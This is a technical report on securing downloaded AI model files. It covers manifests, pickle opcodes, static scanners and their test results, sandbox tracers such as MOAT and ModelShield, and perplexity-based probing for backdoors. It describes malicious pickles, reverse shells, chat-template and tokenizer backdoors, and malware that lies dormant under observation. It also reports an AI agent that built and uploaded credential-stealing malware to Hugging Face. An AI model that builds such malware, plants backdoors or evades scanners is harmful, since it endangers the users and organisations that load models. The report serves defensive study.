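Modelstamp is a Python library that saves a model together with a manifest, a file that records the model's SHA-256 hash, its size and the versions of certain software packages. The user can protect the manifest with an HMAC. When loading the model, Modelstamp checks the manifest and the hash before it rebuilds anything in memory. This order matters because the library saves models with pickle or joblib, a related format, and both can run code during loading.

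Dhekne tested eight situations to see where this protection ends. Four ended in rejection, and Modelstamp accepted the other four by design.

| Situation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the model but not the manifest | Rejected | The hash no longer matches |
| Someone replaces both the model and an unsigned manifest | Accepted | The new hash matches the new model |
| Someone edits the hash in an unsigned manifest | Rejected | The hash no longer matches |
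| Someone edits the model's description in an unsigned manifest | Accepted | Nothing protects the description |
| Someone replaces a signed pair with an unsigned one | Rejected | The user required a signature |
| Someone signs a replacement with an untrusted key | Rejected | The signature is invalid |
| A holder of the shared key signs a replacement | Accepted | The signature is valid |
| Someone supplies an older signed pair | Accepted | The old signature is still valid |

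"Signed" here means protected by an HMAC. All eight results matched Dhekne's predictions. She chose the situations to test whether the software followed its own rules, and used simple Python objects instead of trained models, so the results don't establish a detection rate of 100%.

The last situation is a replay attack. An old version of a model may have a flaw that the publisher has since fixed, but its signature remains valid. An ordinary public-key signature has the same weakness. Dhekne suggests showing which version is current, for example with a counter that only goes up or a timestamp from a trusted authority.

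An organisation can also keep its own list of approved hashes where an attacker cannot edit it. The list would stop both the replay and the replacements that Modelstamp accepted with an unsigned manifest or a shared key, because in each case the model's hash would differ from the approved one. It would detect an edited description only if the organisation also recorded a hash of the manifest.

These checks are fairly quick. The median time was 0.032 seconds for a 10 MiB file and 3.334 seconds for a 1 GiB file, or about 307 MiB per second. At that speed, 140 GB of weights would take around seven minutes. Dhekne measured each size only three times. The files were already in the computer's cache, so a first check from a slow disk would take longer.

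Modelstamp also compares package versions, because an unchanged model can behave differently after a software update. In 14 tests, it reported every planned change to a relevant package and ignored changes to unrelated ones. It tracks nine packages, mostly for traditional machine learning, but not PyTorch or Transformers, so it would not detect a switch to a version of Transformers with the configuration flaws found in 2026.

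### What a well-formed file can still contain

Format rules limit where data goes and how much there is, but place few limits on what it means. In a GGUF file, a hostile chat template with the correct length is as valid as a harmless one. Safetensors forbids surplus bytes, but a safetensors model usually comes with separate settings files. 黃 relays a warning from security analysts that attackers can tamper with those files instead.

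A format check restricts the weights even less. Hugging Face's reader does not examine tensor values, and accepts even infinity and "not a number", a special value for undefined results. The 1024-by-4096 tensor in the example holds 4,194,304 numbers. An attacker who changed some of them to plant a backdoor would not alter the header, the offsets or the file size.

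## What can static analysis find, and how often is it right?

Static analysis examines the contents of a file's parts, while a format check measures the parts themselves. Most static scanners first targeted pickle files, which can call functions as they load.

### How a pickle file calls a function

Python rebuilds a pickled object by running the instructions in the file on a small stack machine. A stack is a list of values that the program adds to and removes from at the top. Each instruction puts a value on the stack, combines values already there, or calls a function with them. When the instructions end, the value on top is the finished object.

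A file of 29 bytes is enough to call Python's harmless `print` function. It holds six instructions:

| Byte | Instruction | Effect | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `GLOBAL 'builtins print'` | Imports the function `print` | `print` |
| 16 | `MARK` | Marks where the arguments start | `print`, mark |
| 17 | `STRING 'hello'` | Adds a piece of text | `print`, mark, `'hello'` |
| 26 | `TUPLE` | Packs everything above the mark into one group of arguments | `print`, `('hello',)` |
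| 27 | `REDUCE` | Calls the function with those arguments | `None` |
| 28 | `STOP` | Returns the top value | empty |

Loading this file prints "hello" on the screen. It returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing", because that is what `print` returns.

A scanner can recover the same call without making it. It reads the instructions in order and keeps its own stack, but where Python would import `print`, the scanner only records the name `builtins.print`. When it reaches `REDUCE`, it has a name and a group of arguments, so it records that the file would call `builtins.print('hello')`. Newer pickle files store the module and function names as ordinary text and join them with the `STACK_GLOBAL` instruction. The scanner has to follow the stack to identify those imports, and Purser does this for both instructions.

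Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) introduced Fickling, a tool for taking pickle files apart and one of the three scanners in eBay's tests. In a sample report from Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024), Fickling labelled a test file `LIKELY_OVERTLY_MALICIOUS` because it contained an unsafe import and an unused variable. An unused variable is a value that the file computes but leaves out of the finished object, which suggests that the file's author wanted the function call that produced it for its side effects. Trail of Bits treats the import as a much stronger sign than the unused variable.

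A function call is not suspicious in itself, because ordinary PyTorch checkpoints call functions to rebuild their tensors. Promptfoo lists `REDUCE` and four other instructions as malicious, but harmless models contain them too. The risk depends on which functions the file calls, and scanners differ in how they determine this.

### Denylists, allowlists and PickleBall

A denylist names the modules and functions that a scanner treats as dangerous. Purser's includes `os` and `subprocess`, which can run commands; `eval`, which runs text as code; and `socket`, which opens network connections. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes Picklescan and ModelScan as tools that search for this kind of dangerous content. A scanner that uses a denylist accepts anything not on the list, so it would correctly pass the `print` file. But Python and its add-on libraries contain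 a vast number of functions, and the scanner would also pass a dangerous one that nobody has listed, so its typical error is to miss a dangerous file.

A scanner with an allowlist accepts only the listed functions. Fickling compares a file's imports with hand-made lists for trusted machine-learning libraries, according to *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026). An allowlist limited to model-building functions would flag the harmless `print` file and any model from a library not yet on the list. False alarms are therefore the typical error, but the scanner can also miss an attack if a listed function can do damage with unusual arguments.

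Purser combines the two by sorting imports into dangerous, safe and unknown. The organisation decides whether an unknown import should block the file, produce a warning or have no effect. A bank and a research laboratory can therefore choose differently, though each must still trade misses against false alarms.

*PickleBall* replaces the hand-made list with a policy that software derives from source code. It first runs static analysis on a machine-learning library and the definition of one class, meaning one type of object that the library can build. The analysis works out which functions the library needs to rebuild such an object, and records which names a file may import and which it may call. PickleBall checks the model file itself only during loading. The program that loads the model selects the policy for the type of object it expects, and PickleBall raises an error if the file tries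 to use anything the policy doesn't allow.

PickleBall's developers guarantee that it blocks any function the model doesn't need, provided that the analysis has correct information about the library's code and data types. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful use of a function the model does need. PickleBall also rejects more than 20% of harmless models, according to Digregorio and colleagues. A likely reason is that Python programs often leave data types unstated, so the analysis can overlook functions that the library uses.

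### Code in other model formats

Keras models can contain a Lambda layer, whose computation is a Python function written by the model's developer. In the current `.keras` format, the file stores this function as encoded text, and Promptfoo warns that the function runs when the model produces output. A scanner can detect the layer by reading the list of layers, and it can decode the function to see what it would do. Purser also flags custom layers because they depend on code from outside Keras and TensorFlow.

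Many developers use Lambda layers for harmless arithmetic, so finding one is only weak evidence that a model is malicious. Digregorio and colleagues note that scanners may flag harmless models for containing Lambda layers and still miss other kinds of malicious files.

ONNX describes a model as a graph of standard operations, to which developers can add custom ones. The code for a custom operation is normally in a separate library on the user's machine. A scanner can report that the model needs extra code, but it can't inspect code that isn't in the file. Purser and ModelAudit also check the paths to any separate weight files. In TensorFlow models, they look for operations that run Python functions or read and write files.

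No scanner covers every format equally well. Purser's developers compared the open-source tools in August 2026 and counted more than 40 formats for ModelAudit, about 35 for Purser, four for Picklescan and three for ModelScan, while Fickling reads only pickle. These counts come from a competitor of the other tools, and they don't measure how thoroughly each format is inspected. For several of the formats counted for Purser, it identifies the file and searches it for signs of data theft but does not analyse its structure.

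Format rules also go out of date. CVE-2025-1550, a Keras flaw disclosed in early 2025, let a model in the supposedly safe `.keras` format run code while loading, even with Keras's safe mode on. Digregorio and colleagues report that after the disclosure, Hugging Face added detection rules from Protect AI that named the flaw, but weeks later other scanners on the hub still failed to flag files that used it. Scanners that relied on known patterns had no rule for the flaw before the disclosure, and afterwards their protection depended on how quickly each supplier wrote one. Researchers have also evaded current scanners in other ways.

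The delay between a disclosure and a new rule depends partly on how a tool receives updates. Purser's project rebuilds its list of loading flaws every week from the OSV database, and users can fetch the list without upgrading the scanner. ModelAudit's checks for known flaws arrive with new releases. A clean result covers only the rules that existed when the scan was run, so an organisation should record the date and scanner version for each scan and repeat it after major updates.

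### Configuration entries and custom Python

In a Transformers model, the `auto_map` configuration entry links the model to custom Python files. Purser flags this and similar entries and matches them with the files they refer to. It then parses the Python into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure, and searches it for commands, network connections and attempts to read passwords or keys from the computer's settings. Purser rates a call at the top level of a file as more severe because it runs as soon as Python imports the file. It also traces how values move through the code, so it doesn't need a dangerous name to be written out in full.

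This check matters because files published as a model can contain malware. On 24 November 2026, a new Hugging Face account published a supposed language model called `llama-3.2-1b-tuned`, whose files held a program for stealing credentials. JFrog investigated the account and, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), has high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, built, uploaded and tested the model. Nobody has identified the person who directed the agent. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run sent the agent's own keys and database password to a public page, which gave JFrog much of its evidence.

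The first model could run its code in three ways. An `auto_map` entry pointed to hostile Python files, two pickle files carried the same program, and the chat template contained code meant to escape its sandbox. The pickles fail by default in PyTorch 2.6 or later, and Transformers blocks the template. A user with current software was therefore exposed mainly through `auto_map`, and only after setting `trust_remote_code` to true.

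Five hours later, the same account published a second model, `mistral-7b-utterance`, with no weights. Hugging Face gave no warning about it. A scanner that looked only for dangerous pickles would have had nothing to examine, but a configuration check could still have found the link to custom code. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Nine of the 13 were malformed test repositories, so the episode amounts to two attacks, too few to show how common this method is.

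An `auto_map` entry is weak evidence of an attack on its own, because honest developers use it too. But few repositories contain custom code, so an organisation could refuse all models that include it with little disruption, and make exceptions after reading the code. ThreatRoundup also recommends pinning a specific version of the repository, so that the organisation keeps loading the files it reviewed even if the publisher later changes them.

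Pinning matters even for users who leave `trust_remote_code` off. Zafran Labs found three flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio, and traced all three to a gap between when the library checked for custom code and when it loaded the files (The Hacker News, *Hugging Face Diffusers Flaws Could Let Model Repositories Execute Arbitrary Code*, 2026). The developers fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 in May 2026. An organisation that runs a static scan on one download and later loads another can have the same gap, so it should load the same local copy it scanned.

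### Chat templates and tokenizers

Static analysis is much better at finding chat templates that can harm the host computer than ones that can mislead the model. Purser searches GGUF templates for expressions that reach outside the template language, for example to the operating system. ModelAudit does the same for templates in GGUF files and tokenizer settings. It also checks for CVE-2024-34359, a flaw that could let a template run code in llama-cpp-python, a program that runs GGUF models. The danger depends on the software that processes the template. Some servers use plain Jinja without the restrictions in Transformers, and the template in JFrog's first case could have worked on those servers.

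The altered templates in Fogel and colleagues' experiments needed no such expressions, only a condition and some text, so a search for dangerous functions would not flag them. Harmless templates also contain conditions and instructions. A scanner could flag every template that tests for a particular phrase in the user's message, but someone would still have to read each one and decide whether the test had a legitimate purpose.

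Comparison with the original developer's template is more promising, because the defender has to read only the lines that differ. Volunteers sometimes correct mistakes in a template when they convert a model, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. An organisation could also keep a list of templates it has reviewed. Hugging Face's GGUF files share so few distinct templates that a short list would probably cover most of its downloads. The result of a comparison holds only for the version compared. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes attackers who published a model first and made its template malicious later.

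Tokenizers are harder to judge by reading. ModelAudit checks vocabulary files for unusual size and for content that doesn't look like a vocabulary, and Palisade looks for hidden characters. Neither check would reveal that two words had swapped places in the list, because every entry would still look normal. A defender who has the base model's tokenizer can compare the two lists entry by entry. Many fine-tuned models add a few tokens at the end of the list, which is usually harmless, but a change to an existing entry needs an explanation.

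### eBay's test of three scanners

Lan and colleagues' comparison of ModelAudit, ModelScan and Fickling gives the most detailed accuracy figures for open-source scanners. The eBay team built 170 artifacts and grouped them into 145 families, so that copies of one file under different names counted once. The families fell into three groups:

- 70 were malicious. Sixty of them would run code during loading, and ten were two-format polyglots.
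- 65 were benign. Fifty were controls that used custom serialization harmlessly, and 15 were checkpoints.
- 10 were damaged pickle files, which the team left without a label.

Each scanner examined every artifact, for a total of 510 scans. On the 135 labelled families, the results were as follows:

| | ModelAudit | ModelScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, flagged | 70 | 22 | 60 |
| Malicious, no judgment | 0 | 48 | 10 |
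| Benign, flagged | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Benign, passed as clean | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Benign, no judgment | 0 | 20 | 15 |
| F1 score | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

Where ModelScan gave no judgment, its results were incomplete. It also returned incomplete results for all ten damaged files, for a total of 78 families. Fickling gave no judgment on files in formats it doesn't support. No scanner passed a malicious family as clean, so the only problems were false alarms and missing judgments.

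ModelScan's perfect F1 score is misleading. F1 combines precision, *P*, the share of flagged items that are malicious, with recall, *R*, the share of malicious items that the scanner flags:

*F*1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Lan and colleagues calculated both shares only from families on which a scanner reached a judgment. ModelScan flagged 22 families, all of them malicious, and wrongly passed none, so *P* and *R* were both 1. The calculation excludes the 48 malicious families that ModelScan left incomplete. To make such omissions visible, the team also reported the share of labelled families that received a judgment, which was 100% for ModelAudit, 81.5% for Fickling and 49.6% for ModelScan.

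The effect of the incomplete results depends on how the pipeline handles them. If it treated them as clean, 48 of the 70 malicious families would get through, and ModelScan's recall would fall to 31% and its F1 score to 0.48. If the pipeline instead held every file that ModelScan did not pass as clean, it would stop all 70 malicious families and only 20 of the 65 benign ones. On this corpus, that would beat ModelAudit, which flagged 60 of the benign families. Lan and colleagues don't explain why so many scans ended early. The 60-second time limit can't be the main cause, because 95% of ModelScan's runs finished within 16.3 seconds.

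In the eBay team's tests, the other two scanners did little to distinguish malicious families from the rest. Fickling flagged all 110 families on which it reached a judgment, so its warnings did not separate them at all. ModelAudit flagged 130 of 135. About 52% of the labelled families were malicious, compared with 54% of those ModelAudit flagged, so a family it flagged was only slightly more likely to be malicious than any other labelled family.

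Lan and colleagues partly defend the two tools, noting that every false alarm flagged custom serialization that could execute code but did nothing harmful in that specimen. Under a policy that bans such constructs, the warnings would be correct. All 50 controls used custom serialization, so the false positive rates of 92% for ModelAudit and 100% for Fickling don't apply to ordinary models, many of which use none.

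### What a second scanner added

The eBay team also tested combining scanners by flagging a family if any scanner flagged it. ModelAudit alone flagged 70 malicious and 60 benign families. Adding ModelScan, or both ModelScan and Fickling, changed neither number. ModelAudit had already flagged every malicious family, so another scanner could not raise the detection rate, and combining scanners this way cannot remove false alarms.

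The published combinations all include ModelAudit, but the result for Fickling and ModelScan together can be calculated from the counts. ModelScan flagged 22 of the 70 malicious families and left the other 48 incomplete. Fickling flagged all 48, so the two together cover all 70. They raise the same 50 false alarms as Fickling alone, ten fewer than ModelAudit.

A second scanner can also help when the first one fails. ModelAudit and Fickling each flagged all 48 malicious families that ModelScan did not finish scanning. But ModelAudit also flagged all 20 benign families that ModelScan did not finish, so a reviewer would still have to separate the malicious files from the benign ones.

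The corpus limits all these results. The team built every specimen itself, so the tests included no malware from real attacks and no attacker who adapted to the scanners. The corpus contained only pickle and PyTorch files, so the results don't cover safetensors, GGUF, ONNX, configurations or chat templates. In a small test, renaming files changed none of the 15 results, but the test didn't alter the files' contents. Lan and colleagues add that scans of this type can't rule out a backdoor in the weights, for which ModelAudit has a separate statistical check.

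The mix of files was also unrealistic, since about half were malicious. Suppose one download in 1,000 is malicious, and a scanner catches every malicious file but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 downloads, it would flag the malicious file and about 50 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its warnings would be correct.

### Other measurements

*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a study for the security training organisation SANS Institute, tests whether a company can rely on static analysis alone to decide which pickle-based models to admit. Nice built clean and poisoned files with three common ways of saving a model, then used them to compare Fickling, ModelScan, PickleScan and pickletools, a disassembler that comes with Python. The tools could detect the inserted code, but some flagged too many clean models and others missed poisoned files in certain formats. Nice concludes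 that a pass-or-fail rule based on a single tool is fragile.

His results on false alarms agree with eBay's. The poisoned files that passed are a more serious failure than any in eBay's results, where ModelScan's gaps at least showed up as incomplete scans. Each study used files made for its own tests, so neither shows how often such failures happen with real downloads.

Tests on files from Hugging Face give lower scores. For *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) collected and labelled 727 pickle-based files from the hub and trained a classifier on features of their instructions, which avoids having to maintain a list of functions. The classifier reached an F1 score of 90%, while ModelScan, Fickling, ClamAV and VirusTotal scored between 7% and 63%. The researchers built both the classifier and the dataset, which favours their method. Their second test is more informative because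 it used the files from the PickleBall study, and the classifier's lead was much smaller there, at 81% to PickleBall's 76%. ModelScan had a perfect score at eBay but scored 63% or less on the *SafePickle* dataset, which shows that F1 depends strongly on the corpus and on how researchers treat missing judgments.

Scanners can also crash. Cisco wrote a program that generates malformed pickle files, and some of them crashed its own scanner until its engineers added more checks.

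Purser's developers report much better figures for their own tool. It detected everything it should have in a set of files with known answers, and raised no false alarms on 79 harmless artifacts, 75 of them real models from Hugging Face. A known-answer set mostly tests whether existing rules still work, so perfect detection on it is little evidence that the tool would catch new attacks. The false-alarm result is more useful, but 79 artifacts is a small sample. Even if they were chosen at random, the true false positive rate could be nearly 4%.

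## What does a sandbox run reveal about the host?

A model's "behaviour" can mean what the computer does while loading or running the model, such as opening files, starting programs or connecting to other machines, or it can mean what the model writes in its answers. A sandbox run tests only the first. A pickle file that steals passwords during loading would fail this test even if it held a good translation model, while a translation model with a planted habit of rhyming could pass because it may never open a file it shouldn't.

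PyTorch warns in its security policy that running an untrusted model is equivalent to running untrusted code. TensorFlow gives the same warning, and both recommend using a sandbox. To detect a dangerous function, a sandbox run only has to record its effect, whereas static analysis has to recognise the function in the file, however the attacker wrote it.

### Recording system calls

A program opens files and network connections through requests to the operating system, known as system calls. A tracer records these calls while the model loads. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) note that the machine-learning library and other supporting software can make thousands of system calls while loading one model, so it is hard to tell which ones the model itself caused.

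ModelTracer, an early tool, treats a few calls, including those that open a network socket or start a program, as signs of an attack. But harmless software makes these calls too. Digregorio and colleagues describe a harmless model that ModelTracer flagged because loading it imported a chain of libraries, one of which briefly opened a socket.

### The idea behind MOAT

In June 2026, Digregorio and colleagues at Politecnico di Milano proposed MOAT, which uses an allowlist of actions instead of a list of suspicious calls. An allowlist is easier to write for models than for software in general, because a framework such as PyTorch or Keras performs most of the operations and loads different models in much the same way. Other programs vary much more, since a text editor and a web browser legitimately do very different things.

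MOAT therefore has a separate allowlist for each framework and phase. The phases are loading, inference (when the model produces an output) and training. If *A* is the set of all possible actions and *E* is the set expected for one framework and phase, the unexpected actions are

*U* = *A* \ *E*.

MOAT treats every action in *U* as suspect. It assumes that *U* contains all harmful actions, and it raises few false alarms only if *U* contains few harmless ones.

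### MOAT's four parts

The first part, action abstraction, translates system calls into actions that matter for security, because the same call can do different things. On Linux, for example, `mmap` can reserve memory or give access to a file, depending on its arguments. An action also includes its target, so reading the model file and reading the computer's list of user accounts count as different actions.

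Boundary definition produces the allowlists. The researchers generated 600 benign models, 100 for each of six ways of saving a model, then loaded and ran them and recorded what happened. They added about 1,000 models from Hugging Face to exercise parts of the frameworks that the generated models might not reach. For each new kind of action, it took an analyst between 10 minutes and 3 hours to check whether a hostile model could abuse the permission. Without this check, a malicious model among the downloads could have added its own actions to an allowlist. The finished lists have 4 to 21 entries each, with 27 different entries in total.

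The orchestrator, the program that runs the model, first imports the libraries and prepares the processor. It then marks the start of the phase, calls the framework's loading function and marks the end. The libraries start up before recording begins, so their startup activity doesn't cause false alarms like the one from ModelTracer.

The tracer pauses the process at each system call, translates the call into an action and checks it against the allowlist. If the action violates the allowlist, RE-MOAT, the researchers' implementation for Linux, logs the call and its arguments. Another implementation could stop the model instead.

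### Loading a PyTorch file

Suppose a defender loads a PyTorch checkpoint under RE-MOAT. The published allowlist for this phase would sort some possible actions as follows:

| Action during loading | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the checkpoint in the model's folder | Expected |
| Read a file from the Python installation | Expected |
| Write to PyTorch's temporary loading folder | Expected |
| Print a message on the screen | Expected |
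| Read the computer's list of user accounts | Violation |
| Open a network connection | Violation |
| Start another program | Violation |

The 29-byte pickle file that calls `print` would therefore load without a warning. The lists also differ between frameworks. Keras runs `uname`, a program that reports the operating system's name, while loading harmless models, so its allowlist permits this. Running `uname` during a PyTorch load would be a violation.

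### How RE-MOAT performed

Digregorio and colleagues first tested 31 proofs of concept (working demonstrations of an attack). Of these, 23 used eight published flaws in Keras and PyTorch, four misused legitimate TensorFlow functions, and four used a Keras weakness that was not yet public. The researchers ran vulnerable versions of the frameworks or switched off their protections to imitate a defender encountering each flaw for the first time. RE-MOAT detected all 31 without rules written for particular flaws.

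This supports the claim that RE-MOAT can detect an attack without information about how it gets in. It is weaker evidence of the variety of harm RE-MOAT can detect, because all 31 demonstrations had one of four goals: planting code, leaking a file, revealing the victim's network address or gaining remote access.

The largest test used PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. The researchers collected 88,789 files but excluded 10,815 that needed software missing from the test machine. RE-MOAT flagged 23 of the remaining 77,974. The researchers inspected those 23 by hand and confirmed that all were malicious. Their effects ranged from running commands to opening a reverse shell, which gives an outsider control of the machine.

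A false positive rate of zero on this many files is strong evidence that harmless models rarely break the allowlists. The test doesn't show how many malicious files RE-MOAT missed, because nobody inspected the 77,951 files it passed. The test also covered only loading.

The researchers tested RE-MOAT on 334 labelled models from the PickleBall study. It made no mistakes, but only after they had changed the labels of 21 files from malicious to benign because loading them did not harm the computer. Eighteen of these files only printed a message or did something similar, and the other three failed or never ran their code. Under the original labels, RE-MOAT missed those 21 of the 80 malicious files, or 26.2%.

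Labelling a file that prints "hello" as either safe or unsafe is defensible. The file does no damage, so a tool that measures damage should pass it. But a model file doesn't need to print anything to supply its weights, and an organisation might reasonably reject one with an inserted function call. The organisation would need static analysis to find the call.

Tracing takes little time. On a laptop, with the frameworks running only on the CPU, setup took 0.13 to 2.27 seconds on average, depending on the framework and phase, and tracing added 0.001 to 3.22 seconds on average. Tracing adds more time when loading larger files, because reading them takes more system calls. During inference, model size has little effect on the added time.

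### Other runtime detectors

Ali and Case's ModelShield marks the start of each loading or inference operation and follows the resulting system calls through any new processes, so it can separate the model's activity from other activity on the machine. It then compares the calls with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. One pattern is opening a credentials file, reading it, connecting to an outside machine and sending a similar amount of data. Reading the file alone does not trigger a warning, whereas RE-MOAT would report it immediately.

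DynaHug learns what is normal instead of using written rules. To build it, Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors*, counted the system calls made while popular models for one task were loading, then trained a classifier to flag models with unusual counts. In their test on text-generation models, DynaHug caught 2,011 of 2,025 malicious files and flagged one of 2,025 benign ones. The researchers had made all but 25 of the malicious files by inserting hostile code into benign models.

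Separate teams have tested all four runtime tools on the PickleBall files:

| Tool | Malicious files flagged | Benign files flagged | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-MOAT | 59 of 80 | 0 of 254 | Digregorio and colleagues |
| ModelTracer | 42 of 80 | 1 of 254 | Digregorio and colleagues |
| ModelShield | 47 of 84 | 0 of 252 | Ali and Case |
| DynaHug | 84 of 84 | 252 of 252 | Ali and Case |

The totals differ because Digregorio and colleagues removed three files that attack only Windows and corrected one wrong label. DynaHug's result is surprising because it scored almost perfectly in its developers' own test. Ali and Case explain that its classifier was trained on text-generation models, so it classed models for other tasks as abnormal. The machine may also have affected the result, since Nambiar and colleagues acknowledge that recorded calls vary with the hardware and software. An organisation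 would probably have to retrain DynaHug on its own machines before using it.

ModelShield missed 37 files. Of these, 23 ran but did nothing that it classifies as harmful. Another five needed missing software packages. After Ali and Case installed the packages, ModelShield detected all five, which raised its total detections to 52.

Ali and Case also used ModelShield to scan 145,000 models uploaded to three hubs in spring 2026, and found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. One was presented as a Qwen2 language model, which should have had about 300 MB of weights, but its weight file was only 10.2 kB and opened a reverse shell. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times, and none of the hub's scanners had flagged it. Ali and Case class only two of the 41 as real-world malware, so most of the others may have been tests by researchers or hobbyists.

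To estimate how many malicious models ModelShield misses, researchers ran several static scanners on 10,000 of the models. The scanners flagged 565, and manual inspection confirmed that eight of these were malicious. ModelShield had caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the framework before their code could run, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further. There may have been more than eight malicious models, because nobody inspected the files that every static scanner had passed.

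The median full ModelShield scan took 12.3 seconds, and 90% finished within 35.5 seconds. A defender would therefore have time to run every downloaded model of ordinary size, not only those that static analysis flags. But Ali and Case limited each file to 5 GB, and many language models are larger.

### Isolating the machine

The sandbox has to contain whatever the model does. Most importantly, it must hold nothing worth stealing. Ali and Case used virtual machines with no sensitive data. *Security model*, the documentation for a sandbox from Union.ai, recommends a separate machine account with no secrets or cloud credentials, so that hostile code that escapes its process gains very little.

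Many sandboxes are containers, which separate a program from the rest of the computer but share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in the kernel could let hostile code escape the container. The PyTorch project cautions users of TorchServe, its model-serving software, that a container does not guarantee isolation from an untrusted model file. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is the safer choice for a file that static analysis has already flagged.

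The defender also has to block network access or record it. Dyana, an open-source sandbox from Dreadnode, keeps its containers offline by default and logs file, network and security events. A blocked connection still leaves a trace because the attempt is a system call, and RE-MOAT needs only the attempt. ModelShield's patterns for data theft require data to leave the machine, so it might miss a theft that the block interrupted. A simulated network that accepts connections and forwards nothing would work better for ModelShield.

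Finally, the defender should start each run from a clean copy of the system and delete that copy afterwards, because a hostile model could alter the system and distort the next scan. Like a format checker, the sandbox needs limits on time and memory. It also needs a limit on the number of new processes, and a run that reaches any of these limits is incomplete.

### What a sandbox run can miss

A sandbox run reveals only the code that ran. Of the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case found, 22 acted during loading and 19 only when the scanner ran the model, so a scanner that stopped after loading would have missed almost half. A scanner that runs the model still gives it only a few inputs, and hostile code may wait for a particular input or date, or until the scan is over.

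Malicious code may also need a different operating system from the sandbox's. ModelShield, which runs on Linux, missed four PickleBall files that attack only Windows. The fake Privacy Filter also worked only on Windows. The user had to run its script by hand, so a sandbox that only called the normal loading function would never have started it.

Malware sometimes checks whether it is being observed and, if so, does nothing malicious. RE-MOAT has no defence against this, and Nambiar and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't try it. Digregorio and colleagues know of no model in circulation that uses this tactic. That is only mildly reassuring, since a model that evaded runtime tools would be less likely to be noticed.

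Digregorio and colleagues designed MOAT to cover only attacks on the computer. They exclude attacks on the model's predictions, such as poisoned training data, so harmful answers are outside its scope. A neural network's calculations are mostly matrix multiplications, which make no system calls. The translator with the "blue teapot" backdoor would therefore produce much the same trace whether it answered in prose or in rhyme.

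## How does behavioural probing of a model work?

A tester looking for the rhyming translator's backdoor has to probe the model's answers and the probabilities behind them. A language model's output also depends on its settings and on chance, so an odd answer is evidence against the file only if the tester can rule out other causes.

### Fixing the test conditions

The tester should probe the exact file that the organisation will deploy and record its hash. A test of the developer's original release doesn't cover a GGUF copy made by somebody else. The template and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model) should also match those in production. In Fogel and colleagues' experiments the whole backdoor was in the template, so a tester who swapped in a clean one would have missed it.

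Sampling settings determine how software picks each token from the model's probabilities. At a temperature of zero it always takes the most probable token, which makes a test easy to repeat but leaves out every less likely answer. At higher temperatures those answers appear some of the time, so the tester has to run each prompt repeatedly. A behaviour that occurs in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of not appearing in ten runs (0.9¹⁰) and a 0.5% chance of not appearing in fifty. The test record should list the temperature, the random seed and any limits on length or token choice.

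Many models can also call tools, such as a web browser or an e-mail program. The model writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments, and the surrounding software carries it out. During a test, dummy tools record each request and return a prepared reply, so no e-mail is sent and every run starts from the same information.

The last requirement is a control model that goes through the same test. Without one, a tester who finds that a model complies with 74% of unsafe requests can't tell from that rate alone whether it is normal for the model's family or somebody has altered the model. Google's *Introducing AMS* (2026), a post about a scanner for open-weight models, cites a 74% rate for models with modified safety behaviour and 19% for the originals.

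Testers usually compare the suspect model with its base version, but the two can differ even without a backdoor. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) point out in *Localize-and-Detect* that harmless fine-tuning also changes a model's token probabilities. A second comparison model, fine-tuned for the same purpose without a backdoor, would help separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of a backdoor, but defenders rarely have one.

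### The perplexity gap

A tester doesn't have to wait for a model to produce a hostile string. The tester can supply the finished string and read off how probable the model found each token. Perplexity combines those probabilities into one number. For a string of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ)),

where *p*(*t*ᵢ) is the probability of token *i* given the tokens before it, and the logarithms are natural ones. A perplexity of 1 means that the model predicted every token with certainty. Higher values mean that the string was less expected.

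The perplexity gap compares the suspect model with a reference model:

*R* = reference perplexity / suspect perplexity.

Suppose the string is the web address of an attacker's server. Its tokens have a mean log-probability of −6.2 in the reference model and −0.4 in the suspect. The perplexities are exp(6.2) ≈ 493 and exp(0.4) ≈ 1.49, so *R* is about 330. The reference model gives a typical token of the address a probability of 0.2%, and the suspect gives it 67%.

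A gap that large needs an explanation, because an arbitrary address is hard to guess. If an attacker fine-tuned the suspect model on many examples containing the address, each example would have raised the probability of the address's tokens, and the model may have memorised the address.

The method works only on strings that the tester already has, so it has the same weakness as a scanner's denylist. Also, if a backdoor makes its string probable only after the trigger, scoring the string alone could produce a small gap.

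Legitimate fine-tuning can also raise *R*. A model fine-tuned on manuals for network administrators will predict addresses and shell commands better than its base version. The tester can check for this by computing *R* for harmless strings of the same form. If one hostile address scores 330 and twenty invented ones score about 2, the suspect model was probably trained on that address. If they all score in the hundreds, fine-tuning on the subject matter is a better explanation. Both models should also use the same tokenizer, because perplexity is an average per token and splitting the text differently changes the average.

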